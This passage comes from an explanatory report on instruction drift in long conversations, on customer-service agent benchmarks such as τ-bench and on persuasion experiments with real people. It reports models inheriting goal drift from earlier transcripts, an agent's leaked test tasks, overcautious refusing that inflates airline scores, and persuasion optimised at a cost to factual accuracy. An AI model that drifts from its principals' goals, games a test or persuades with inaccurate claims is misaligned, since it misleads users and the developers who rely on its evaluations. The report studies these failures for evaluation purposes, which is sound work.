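Two of the models lost more than half their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of it. All three grew warmer in the cold role, though they kept 72 to 85 percent of the original distance. Both characters faded faster in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health than in conversations about entertainment. The careers assistant similarly risks drifting from gentle challenge to reassurance, perhaps fastest when the nurse is most upset.

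Reani and colleagues tested models that were already old, and the user's lines never responded to what the model had said. The program also trimmed long conversations, so some of the drift may come from losing early replies that were in character, or from losing the character prompt itself if the program did not keep it. The raters used to calibrate the judge agreed less about how human the replies seemed than about empathy, so the ratings of humanness are weaker evidence.

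*The Assistant Axis*, discussed in the first section, finds drift in the opposite direction. Its axis is the difference between a model's average internal activity when it answers as itself and when it plays other characters. The researchers tracked three open models through conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users and no system prompt. The models stayed near their default during coding and writing help but moved away from it when users described emotional difficulties or pressed them about their own nature.

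The user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the change from the previous reply. The model seems to be responding to what the user has just written more than drifting steadily. One vulnerable message from the nurse could move the model along the axis early in the conversation, and a practical question about course fees could move it back.

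The two findings may be compatible. Reani and colleagues compared each character's replies with what the same model would say to the same user without the character, and that default can itself change during an emotional conversation. A warmer, more human reply could therefore be closer to the model's usual response to distress but farther from its ordinary assistant character. In both cases the conversation moves the model away from the style its developer chose, and the developer needs to know the direction of the change to correct it.

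### When the transcript teaches the wrong lesson

A model's own earlier replies also serve as examples of how to reply. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) test how strong this influence is by giving a model an instruction, such as to answer in a particular language, then inserting earlier assistant messages that all do something else. The model's next reply has to follow either the instruction or the pattern. Across 13 models, 16 instructions and up to 50 turns, average rates of following the instruction ranged from 1 to 99 percent. These rates were largely uncorrelated with the models' general ability, so switching to a more capable model doesn't necessarily help.

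The inserted messages are artificial, but a model can create the same pattern by breaking a rule once. As an invented example, suppose the log-odds of keeping the two-sentence limit start at 3 and fall by 1 with each breach. The chance of keeping it is then 95 percent at first, 88 percent after one breach, 73 percent after two and 50 percent after three. A model with this tendency could look reliable for a long time and then deteriorate quickly.

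A model can also inherit the pattern from a different one. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had models manage a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to favor the environment. The team measured drift as

$$0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{\text{money serving the goal} - \text{money working against it}}{\text{total budget}}$$

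This score is 0 when all the money goes toward the goal and 1 when it all goes against it. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted and the newer models hardly drifted. The team then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini, with its record in their context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure when they managed the fund from the start, generally kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal.

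Hierarchy training may not prevent this, because the ability to follow the higher-priority of two conflicting instructions was only loosely related to the ability to detect that a long transcript had departed from both. When a user directly asked for the opposite goal, Qwen3-235B kept to the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it readily inherited drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly obeyed the user, but in another test it switched reliably when the team changed the goal in the system prompt.

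Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. Several models bought the right shares with new money but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. When the prompt stated that the full budget included existing holdings, GPT-5 mini returned to the goal consistently. Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, where they only had to put patients in order, so the size of the effect depends on the setting.

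A careers service could create this problem by using a cheap model for routine messages and passing difficult conversations to a better one. The better model would receive a transcript in which the assistant had already been giving advice without asking. Passing on a summary of what the nurse had said would probably be safer than passing on the assistant's earlier replies.

### Remedies and their measured effects

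The simplest remedy is to restate the rule after a failure and ask the model to resume following it. When Zhu and Yuan did this, it fully restored compliance in 53 percent of Gemini's failed scenarios and in 67 to 100 percent of the other models'. They also tested a more elaborate method that inserts the current rules before every reply, rewrites them as checkable conditions, and has the model retry up to twice if its reply fails. The table shows the percentage of successful replies at turn 12.

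| Model | No remedy | Reminder | Structured restatement with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0 | 97.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96.0 | 97.6 | 98.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0 | 92.0 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0 | 65.6 | 78.4 |

Inserting the rules accounted for 62 percent of the recovery, rewriting them for 14 percent and retrying for 24 percent. These must be shares of the improvement, not of all the lost compliance, because Gemini still failed more than a fifth of the time. Insertion alone used about 13 percent more tokens, and the full method used 18 to 47 percent more, depending on how often the model retried.

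Restating a rule works badly when the rule is out of date. In 35 tests where the user withdrew or revised a rule partway through, models followed the old rule once when they had only the conversation, 26 times when the program kept inserting the old rule, and never when it inserted the new one. Likewise, if the program inserts "Ask before advising" before every reply, the assistant may keep questioning a nurse who has already explained everything. The program should update the inserted text as the conversation progresses, for example by recording that the nurse has described the night shifts and now wants to compare options.

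Reminders may also help less as models improve. Guo and colleagues found that repeating the trusted instruction after the user's message made the original GPT-5 Mini more obedient but slightly less capable. After hierarchy training, the safeguards they tested improved obedience little and reduced ability more than before, and some reduced both.

A developer with access to a model's internal activity can instead adjust it directly. *The Assistant Axis* tests *activation capping*, which prevents the model from moving too far from its default character. If h is the internal activity at one layer, v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest permitted position along it, the program replaces h with

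$$h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

With τ at 5, activity at position 3 moves up to 5, and activity at position 8 stays at 8. Applying this cap to several layers at once cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent on prompts that cast the model in harmful roles, without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. But the cap holds the model near its *trained* default. It could stop the careers assistant from losing its composure with a distressed nurse, but it would not enforce the two-sentence limit, and it could well interfere with an unusual character that a developer had asked for.

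Steering a model toward a particular developer's rule is harder. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) shows that a simple classifier can predict from a model's internal activity which of two conflicting instructions it will follow, with 93 to 97 percent accuracy across three models. But equally accurate classifiers pointed in different directions, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which direction to steer in. Split-Softmax, the remedy Li's team proposed in 2024, instead increases attention to the system prompt. When Chen and colleagues tested it on conflicting instructions, compliance rose by only 0.01 in four models and fell from 0.58 to 0.52 in the fifth. However, those tests had a single user request, so there was no effect of a long conversation for the method to counteract.

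Training on long conversations would address the cause more directly, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. LIMA improved sharply with 30 example dialogues, though that test used short chats and didn't cover lasting rules. IH-Challenge and HIPO both reward a single reply to a conflict, and Zhu and Yuan describe a training remedy for lost rules as an open challenge. The methods for rewarding whole conversations could provide that remedy by checking the rule at every turn and reducing the reward for each breach.

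The training conversations should also include replies that break the rule. If every earlier reply follows it, the model can produce the right answer either by following the instruction or by continuing the pattern. Developers could add rule-breaking replies earlier in the conversation and train only on a final reply that returns to the rule. Testing the model on Camassa and Shiller's conflicts, using instructions held out of training, would then show whether it had learned to recover or had only memorized the corrections.

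## Testing goal completion with simulated users

A customer-service agent can keep every reply short and polite and still refund the wrong item. Developers test whether an agent completes its task by having it talk to a simulated user and then comparing what changed with an answer key. CollabLLM and SocialRL used simulated users for training, but in a test the agent's parameters stay fixed. The score is only as reliable as the simulated user and the answer key.

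### A task from τ-bench

The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench (tau-bench), released in June 2024. Its latest version is *𝜏³-Bench*, from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a written goal that the agent can't see. The agent has a service policy and a set of tools for reading and changing a database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one a correct solution would produce.

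*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) describes a retail task in which a customer named Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. GPT-4o, playing the customer, asks for the return without giving an order number. The agent has to identify customers before it changes anything, so it asks for a name and ZIP code and uses them to find the order. GPT-4o then confirms that the return is only for the purifier and asks for the refund through PayPal.

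When a simulated customer wants to return part of an order, the agent succeeds if the database records that return. It fails if it returns the whole order, or if it promises a return without calling the tool, even if the customer sounds pleased. Hiding the customer's goal from the agent makes the test harder and more useful, because an agent that never asks for missing details will usually get them wrong.

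A careers service could use the same design to test whether its assistant books the right adviser, since a program can check the calendar. The instruction "End with a plan the user chose" is harder to test this way because no database records whose idea a plan was, so the service would need a judge to read the conversation.

### Succeeding every time

A company gets the same request from many customers, so it needs to know how often its agent would succeed again. τ-bench therefore reports *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If the agent succeeded c times in n attempts, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes, averaged over tasks:

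$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts at a task, its pass^1 is 75 percent. Of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, 15 contain only successes, so its pass^4 is 21 percent. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power would give 32 percent, but this overestimates the true value on average, because a lucky set of attempts raises the fourth power more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

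The similar-looking *pass@k* is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Here it would be 100 percent for four attempts, since only two of the eight failed. That measure suits a programmer who can pick the best of several drafts, but it doesn't suit customer service, where the customer gets only one attempt.

pass^k also separates agents that look alike on average. One agent might succeed three times in four on every task, while another always succeeds on three-quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Both have a pass^1 of 75 percent. For the agent that is erratic everywhere, pass^4 is about 32 percent, and for the agent with fixed strengths and weaknesses it is still 75. The fixed failures are easier to live with, because a company can find those requests and send them to a person.

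When τ-bench appeared, GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25 percent. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) ran the newer GPT-5.4 four times on each task of τ²-bench, the second version of the test. The last column of the table shows what pass^4 would be if every task had the same chance of success.

| Domain | Tasks | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass^4 with equal chances |
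|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 64.0% | 46.0% | 16.8% |
| Retail | 114 | 80.0% | 59.6% | 41.0% |
| Telecom | 114 | 38.4% | 19.3% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4 was far more consistent than a series of coin tosses, and it reliably succeeded or reliably failed at many tasks. It still failed at least once in four attempts on more than half of the airline tasks.

The airline average combines two kinds of task with very different results. In 24 of the 50 tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, and the agent has to refuse. GPT-5.4 succeeded in all four attempts (pass^4) on 75 percent of these. In the other 26, the agent has to make a permitted change correctly, and GPT-5.4's pass^4 was only 19 percent. An overly cautious agent can therefore get a respectable average, so developers should report refusals and changes separately.

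### What a score depends on besides the model

GPT-5.4 scores about 60 percent on a single attempt across all 278 tasks. *τ-Voice*, also with 278 tasks built on τ²-bench, reports 85 percent for the older GPT-5 with reasoning. Differences in how long the models reason, in the simulated customer and in the repair of faulty tasks are more likely explanations for the gap than the newer model being so much worse at customer service. Scores from different test set-ups therefore shouldn't be ranked together.

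An agent's score also depends on the software around the model. Kang and colleagues turned each service policy into a flowchart and had a separate copy of GPT-5.4 track the conversation's position in it and give the agent the next step. This raised pass^4 from 19 to 61 percent in telecom, where the policy prescribes many steps in a fixed order, but only from 60 to 61 percent in retail. Putting the same flowchart in the agent's own system prompt worked much worse. On a 40-task telecom subset, it raised pass^4 from 25 to 32.5 percent, compared with 67.5 percent for the separate tracker. On a retail subset, it lowered pass^4 from 57.5 to 35 percent, which suggests that a long written procedure can hinder an agent.

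Sierra has made the test harder in two ways. In its new banking tasks, the agent has to search 698 documents for the rules and sometimes for the names of the tools it needs. GPT-5.2, the best model at release, completed about 25 percent of these tasks, and 40 percent when Sierra gave it the right documents. Stronger models have appeared since, but the small gain means that most failures came after the search. In the voice version, agents completed 31 to 51 percent of tasks with clean audio and 26 to 38 percent with noise, accents and interruptions. They often misheard a name or email address at the start and could not identify the customer. According to Harbor's *tau3-bench*, the collection now has 375 tasks in four domains, including banking.

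Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency separately from success for 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran every task five times. If p is the share of successes on a task, their score for it is

$$(2p - 1)^2$$

The consistency score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36. Over two years of model releases, consistency improved much less than accuracy, even though the researchers removed random sampling wherever possible. Small rounding differences in the hardware can still change a token, and in a long conversation one changed token can lead to a different outcome.

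An agent can be consistent without completing many tasks. On Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard in March 2026, the top agent completed 83.1 percent of tasks with a consistency of 0.77, while an agent that completed 32.1 percent had a consistency of 0.69 because it mostly failed the same tasks each time. Rephrasing the instructions changed some models' results more than simulated technical faults did.

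### Faults in the tasks

The clean leaderboard exists because 24 of the original 50 airline tasks contain errors. Some answer keys have the wrong passenger details. Others require the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbids it to cancel, so an agent that follows the policy fails. Some requests are vague, and some are now impossible because their dates have passed. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped these tasks, every model's accuracy rose, and the models' stated confidence matched their results better. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

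Test tasks can also leak to the agent being tested. Princeton HAL withdrew one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard in December 2025 because the example conversations in the agent's prompt included tasks from the test.

Sierra has corrected many tasks in the latest version, drawing on an audit by Amazon and suggestions from Anthropic and others. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) nevertheless gave the airline tasks low marks. Two language models rated, from 1 to 10, how well each expected result fitted the customer's request and the policy, and the averages ranged from 3.5 to 5.3. These scores are partly unfair, because the answer keys usually state only the final result, and a judge looking for a full description of good conduct will mark them down.

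Their count of the rules the tasks test is more useful. According to one judge, only 31 percent of the policy's rules came up in at least three tasks where the customer asked for something the rule forbids. The other judge put the figure at 46 percent. An agent could ignore many of the remaining rules without losing a point. A careers service that writes its own test should therefore list its rules and check that several simulated users give the assistant a reason to break each one.

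### When the request arrives in pieces

τ-bench mixes several difficulties: finding out what the customer wants, applying the policy and using the tools. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, isolated the effect of learning the request gradually. They took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces. In one, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to make 60. The split version opens by asking how long until he is ready for the snowball fight, and the numbers come later, at most one piece per turn.

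GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. The models were not told that information was missing. The conversation stopped when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. Fifteen models attempted every instruction ten times in each of three forms, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. The table shows GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100.

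| Task | Whole request | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Write a database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Call the right tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describe a table in a sentence | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Solve a school arithmetic problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarize documents with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

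When the request came in pieces, performance fell by a relative average of 39 percent across all models and tasks, equivalent to a score dropping from 50 to 30.5. Every model did worse on every task, and the strongest model's performance fell by about the same percentage as the weakest's.

The middle column is the control for any information lost when an instruction is split and reworded. Models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95.1 percent of their original performance, so the loss comes from spreading the request over a conversation. In a smaller trial with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the request over two turns made results much less reliable, and splitting it over eight was not much worse. Translation was not affected, presumably because a model can translate each new sentence without revising the earlier ones.

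These results fit with those of StateTrack-Bench, where models mostly kept following a rule the user set near the start of the conversation. Remembering a fixed instruction is easier than revising an answer as new requirements come in.

### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and Hayashi divide the loss into two parts. For each instruction they take the ten scores S and compute

$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90}(S), \qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

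where P₉₀ and P₁₀ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good attempt, and unreliability is the distance between a good attempt and a bad one. When the request came in pieces, aptitude fell by an average of 16 percent, while unreliability more than doubled, rising by 112 percent. They conclude that the models mostly keep their ability but use it erratically.

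That conclusion is less certain than the measures make it seem. Four of the six tasks allow only a score of 0 or 100. On those tasks, a model that succeeds in eight of ten attempts and one that succeeds in two of ten both have a 90th percentile of 100 and a 10th percentile of 0. Both get the best possible score for aptitude and the worst for unreliability, so the measures could miss a large decline in ability. The pass^k metric would distinguish the two models, since pass^4 is 33 percent with eight successes in ten and zero with two.

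The conversations were clearly less predictable when the simulated user gave the request in pieces. Removing randomness from GPT-4o's choice of tokens cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when it received the whole request at once. When the request came in pieces, unreliability stayed around 30 points even with randomness at its lowest setting for both GPT-4o and the simulated user.

### Four causes, and what a recap repairs

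Laban and Hayashi looked through the conversations for reasons and found four.

- **Answering too early.** On the code and arithmetic tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth had an average score of 30.9. Those in which it waited until the last fifth averaged 64.4.
- **Building on earlier mistakes.** Models kept parts of their wrong answers as new details came in. Even their correct programs were 27 percent longer than those they wrote from the whole request.
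- **Neglecting the middle.** In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20 percent of citations went to documents from that turn, but only 8 percent to documents from the second or third.
- **Saying too much.** On five of the six tasks, shorter replies went with better results. Long replies tend to contain more assumptions, which the model may later treat as the user's requirements.

The evidence about early answers is weaker than the size of the gap suggests. Each conversation ended at the first correct answer, so a correct first attempt always came near the end. If the researchers measured progress relative to the turns that took place, this alone would produce part of the gap. The comparison of long and short replies is less confounded because it compares the same model's attempts at the same instruction.

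All four faults appear in the nurse's conversation. An assistant that recommends a part-time course in its first reply may keep defending the course after it learns about the night shifts. Preference training probably contributes by making assistants ask fewer follow-up questions, as it did in the Grounding Gaps experiments.

Repeating the user's information helps only partly. The researchers tried restating everything in a final message and, separately, repeating all the earlier information in each user message.

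| Form of the request | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then a final recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Every message repeats the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The final recap contains the same information as the single message in the second row, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with it. The difference must come from the conversation before the recap, including the model's own wrong answers. It works better to ask the model to collect everything the user has said and then start a new conversation with that summary.

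The newest models in the experiment date from spring 2025, so the 39 percent figure doesn't indicate how large the problem is in late 2026. GPT-5.4's results on τ²-bench suggest that models are still unreliable over several turns, but they can't show how much of this comes from receiving the request in pieces. The experiment is easy to repeat. It costs about $5,000 for the original set, and any developer can split its own test instructions in the same way.

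The simulated user was also unusually helpful. It supplied every piece, whether or not the model asked, and never gave up or changed its mind. Laban and Hayashi expect real conversations to go worse for this reason. But real users can notice a wrong assumption and correct it, which this simulated user had no instruction to do.

### Simulated customers and real people

In a study reported in March 2026, Zhou and colleagues compared simulated users with real people. They had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 τ-bench tasks, with the same written goals and the same agent, GPT-5.2.

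The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations when people played the customer. It did better when most general-purpose models played the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8 percent. The conversation about the air purifier shows why. The person playing the customer, Daiki Johnson, typed only a name and ZIP code, ran into an identification error, and could not say which order it was, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, volunteered which details it had and which it lacked, and finished in three turns.

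The same differences appeared across the tasks. Twenty-nine percent of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49 percent of its messages, while people did so in 15 percent of theirs. When the agent brought up the wrong flight reservation, the person repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologized and suggested something else for the agent to do. An agent that has only interacted with simulated customers like this has had little exposure to confusion or impatience.

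Making the simulator more realistic is difficult. The researchers told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite, as they wanted, but it now expressed uncertainty twice as often as people do and showed no more frustration than before. The agent's success rates with the simulator also moved further from its success rates with people. Four models specially trained to imitate people or users did no better overall, and stronger general models were not reliably better simulators.

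The results for success rates alone are better, though. The team grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success with simulated and human customers in each group. The average difference was 9.6 percentage points with GPT-4o as the customer, compared with 8.1 between two groups of people. GPT-4o therefore came nearly as close to the human results as a second group of people would, despite writing so differently. A developer who only wants the success rate should choose a simulator based on how closely it reproduces human success rates rather than how human it sounds.

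People's judgments of success also differed from the program's scores. Of the conversations that the program scored as failures, people judged 70.6 percent successful. Of those it scored as successes, people judged 33 percent unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the automatic score misses what users care about. That is partly right, but a customer can't see the database and may be happy with a refund that the policy forbids. The faulty answer keys in the airline tasks may also explain some of the difference. A service needs both the program's score, which measures the company's objective, and the survey, which measures the customer's.

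A language model is a poor substitute for human respondents in the survey. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness far higher than people did and also gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again, but it was slightly less likely to judge the task complete.

The human results also have weaknesses. The participants were paid to play a part, so some failures may have come from participants misreading their instructions. A real customer with a broken purifier would also have more at stake. All the participants lived in the United States, and most spoke English as their first language.

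Simulated tests are still useful for finding faults cheaply and for repeating the same test after every change to an agent. An agent that fails with a patient customer who supplies every detail is unlikely to do better with an impatient one. However, the success rate in simulation cannot be assumed to hold for people without a check. This study also does not establish that simulators rank competing agents correctly, because the people talked to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents widely in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

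### Ability and the pursuit of a goal

A high score shows that an agent can reach the goal under the test conditions, but not that it was pursuing the goal. The difference appears when conditions change. For example, an agent that refunds the right item by following a learned routine may follow the same routine when the customer wants something slightly different.

Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose to measure how far a model uses the abilities it has toward the goal it was given. They test the skills that a task requires one at a time, work out how well a model with those skills could do on the whole task, and compare this with how well it does. In simplified form:

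$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{score of random behavior}}{\text{score its abilities allow} - \text{score of random behavior}}$$

Suppose an agent identifies customers correctly 95 percent of the time, finds the right order 90 percent of the time and fills in the return correctly 90 percent of the time. If these steps are independent, it should complete about 77 percent of returns. If it completes 60 percent and random behavior completes none, its goal-directedness is 60/77, or about 0.78. Two agents that both complete 60 percent of returns can have very different scores, since one may be doing all it can while the other may be giving up early.

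Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested did not fully use their abilities, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. This result depends on having a complete list of skills. Laban and Hayashi's models could solve most problems from a single message, so their failures over several turns might look like a lack of effort, but they show a lack of ability if combining information across turns is a separate skill.

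A deeper objection is that the goal is part of how an observer describes the agent. We can say that a thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room at 20 degrees without assuming that it has wishes. A customer-service agent that apologizes at length but never processes a return scores badly if the goal is a return, but could score perfectly if the goal is to sound sorry. The philosopher Daniel Dennett answers this kind of worry by arguing that attributing a goal is justified when it predicts behavior better than the alternatives do. On that view, the useful test is whether the attributed goal still predicts the agent's behavior in a new situation.

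*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks for evidence in both a model's behaviour and its internal activity. The researchers had a language model move through a grid toward a target and compared its moves with the best route. They also trained *probes*, small classifiers meant to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes could recover a rough map of the model's position and the target's. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map, including some that were wrong on the real grid. When a wrong move fits the model's inaccurate map, it looks more like a failed attempt to reach the target than like aimlessness.

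This is better evidence of goal pursuit than a success rate, but a probe shows only that the information is present in the model. The agreement between that information and the model's moves doesn't prove that the model used it. A customer's wishes are also much harder to locate than a square on a grid. Developers can get some of the same evidence about a booking agent from its behavior alone. They could make half the simulated customers want the cheapest flight and half want the earliest, then check whether the agent's questions and searches change along with its final booking.

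## Checking the objective in conversations with real people

Developers can use a simulated customer to test whether an agent books the right flight, but a simulated customer has no real opinions or career worries for a conversation to change. When an objective concerns the person using the assistant, developers have to assess that person before and after the conversation. They also have to read what the assistant wrote, because a person can end up better or worse off for reasons unrelated to the assistant's instructions.

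### Training for a change of belief

The largest test of an outcome goal with real people concerns political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models. Each model had to persuade its partner of a given position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a percentage scale before and after the conversation. The effect is the difference in average final rating between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

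The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further in conversation than with a 200-word message it had written. Between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

The second experiment compared two ways of making open models more persuasive. The team used the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, both already tuned on ordinary dialogues. The first method, imitation, trained the models further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. For the second, the team trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the person's opinion. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

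Imitation added 0.26 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Choosing among replies added 2.32 points and raised the small Llama from about 6 points to 9, level with the much larger GPT-4o. One likely reason for the difference is that some people in the successful conversations were ready to change their minds anyway, and imitation copies whatever the model wrote to them. The reward model could also learn from conversations that did little to change people's minds.

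The second method is selection, not reinforcement learning, because the language model's parameters stay the same. Like RLHF, it can only favor replies that the model already writes, and choosing the best of 12 makes any one reply at most 12 times as probable. If the predicted effects of the replies follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the best of 12 has an expected effect of

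$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of }12] \approx \mu + 1.63\,\sigma$$

With 20 replies, the multiplier rises only to 1.87. The gain depends mainly on σ, how much the replies differ from one another. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that replies from commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 vary less, which may explain why selection added only 0.63 points on average for these models. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model could produce larger gains, but with a greater risk of over-optimization.

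### The cost in accuracy

The team also used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Comparison | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with imitation, against without | +0.26 | +4.89 |
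| Llama with chosen replies, against without | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025, against August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Accuracy fell where persuasion rose, including when the prompt caused the rise. Of eight persuasion strategies, telling the model to present facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was told to present facts and evidence, raters judged 62 percent of its claims accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

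False claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama to make information up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. They think the number of claims matters more, since each additional claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. But that can explain only part of the gain from the reward model. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models' replies, which at this rate would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points.

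A careers service could take the same approach and reward its assistant for making users more confident in a plan. The assistant might then make users more confident but also invent salary figures. The service would need to score accuracy separately or set a minimum for it, as Meituan's researchers set a limit on refunds. Its users could also leave at any time, whereas these participants were paid, and nobody yet knows how long people would keep up such dense conversations without pay.

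### A career agent and its system prompt

Belief change can be measured with a single number, but a system prompt usually contains many rules to check. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) audited an agent much like the careers assistant. GPT-4o led young adults through four days of career reflection, in which they chose a goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy, planned three steps and imagined their future selves. A randomly chosen control group answered nearly the same questions in a survey form instead. The trial ran twice in 2025, first with students and then with a broader American sample, and the team rewrote the system prompt in between.

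The audit covers all 17,930 messages between the agent and the 185 people who talked with it. The researchers defined nine moves that the agent's messages could contain, including praise, advice, an open question, a challenge and a demand to decide. A challenge had to raise a doubt that the participant had not mentioned. If a participant worried about money and the agent asked to hear more, that counted as a follow-up question rather than a challenge.

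Two people independently coded 200 messages. The researchers then tested four language models against the labels both people agreed on, and used the best ones to code everything else. For challenges, Claude Sonnet 5 reached a kappa of 0.85 with the human labels, while the other three models reached between 0.20 and 0.39.

The table compares the two prompts. The percentages are shares of the agent's messages.

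| Behavior | First prompt | Result | Second prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences or fewer | Be concise | 24% | Write one or two sentences | 72% |
| Several questions at once | Ask one at a time | 39% | No such limit | 42% |
| Praise or reassurance | Do not overdo it | 84% | Do not be overly agreeable | 51.7% |
| Challenge | Not mentioned | 1.1% | Ask gently challenging questions | 1.2% |
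| Advice | Offer suggestions | 20% | Not mentioned | 8% |

The model followed the two-sentence limit best, but less consistently as each session went on. Early on, 82 percent of replies kept to the limit, but after the fifteenth turn only 62 percent did. Brief openings such as "Great" made up about 40 percent of the praise counted, so substantial praise appeared in roughly a third of messages. Praise depended little on what people wrote. The model praised them about half the time whether they were exploring options, describing a bad day or typing a few words, and 67 percent of the time when they committed to something.

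The table suggests that the agent kept most easily to instructions that matched its habits. This is a weaker conclusion than that of Nepal and colleagues, who say that the agent followed only rules that could be checked, and none about manner. The agent often broke the one-question rule, although questions are easy to count, and only 7 percent of sessions reached the minimum of fifteen user responses that the first prompt required. Praise fell sharply under the firmer wording, but the participants had also changed, so the prompt may not be the cause. The second prompt also asked for open-ended questions, which the agent included in 79 percent of its messages, about the same as before.

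The figure for challenges is the least certain. The two human coders agreed on 93 of 100 agent messages, but their kappa was only 0.34. Kappa compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.93 - 0.894}{1 - 0.894} \approx 0.34$$

Both coders marked most messages as containing no challenge, so chance agreement is high and they agreed on very few challenges. Claude's score of 0.85 is based on those few. The true rate could well be several times 1.2 percent, but challenges would still be rare.

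The challenges were also rare enough to miss. The average participant in the second study received 57 messages from the agent over four days, and at a rate of 1.2 percent, about 0.7 of those would be challenges. Fifty-five percent of participants never received one. Scattering the challenges at random would leave about 51 percent without any, so the agent may have treated everyone the same. A developer who read a few of these transcripts would see friendly conversations with nothing obviously wrong.

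### What happened to people's plans

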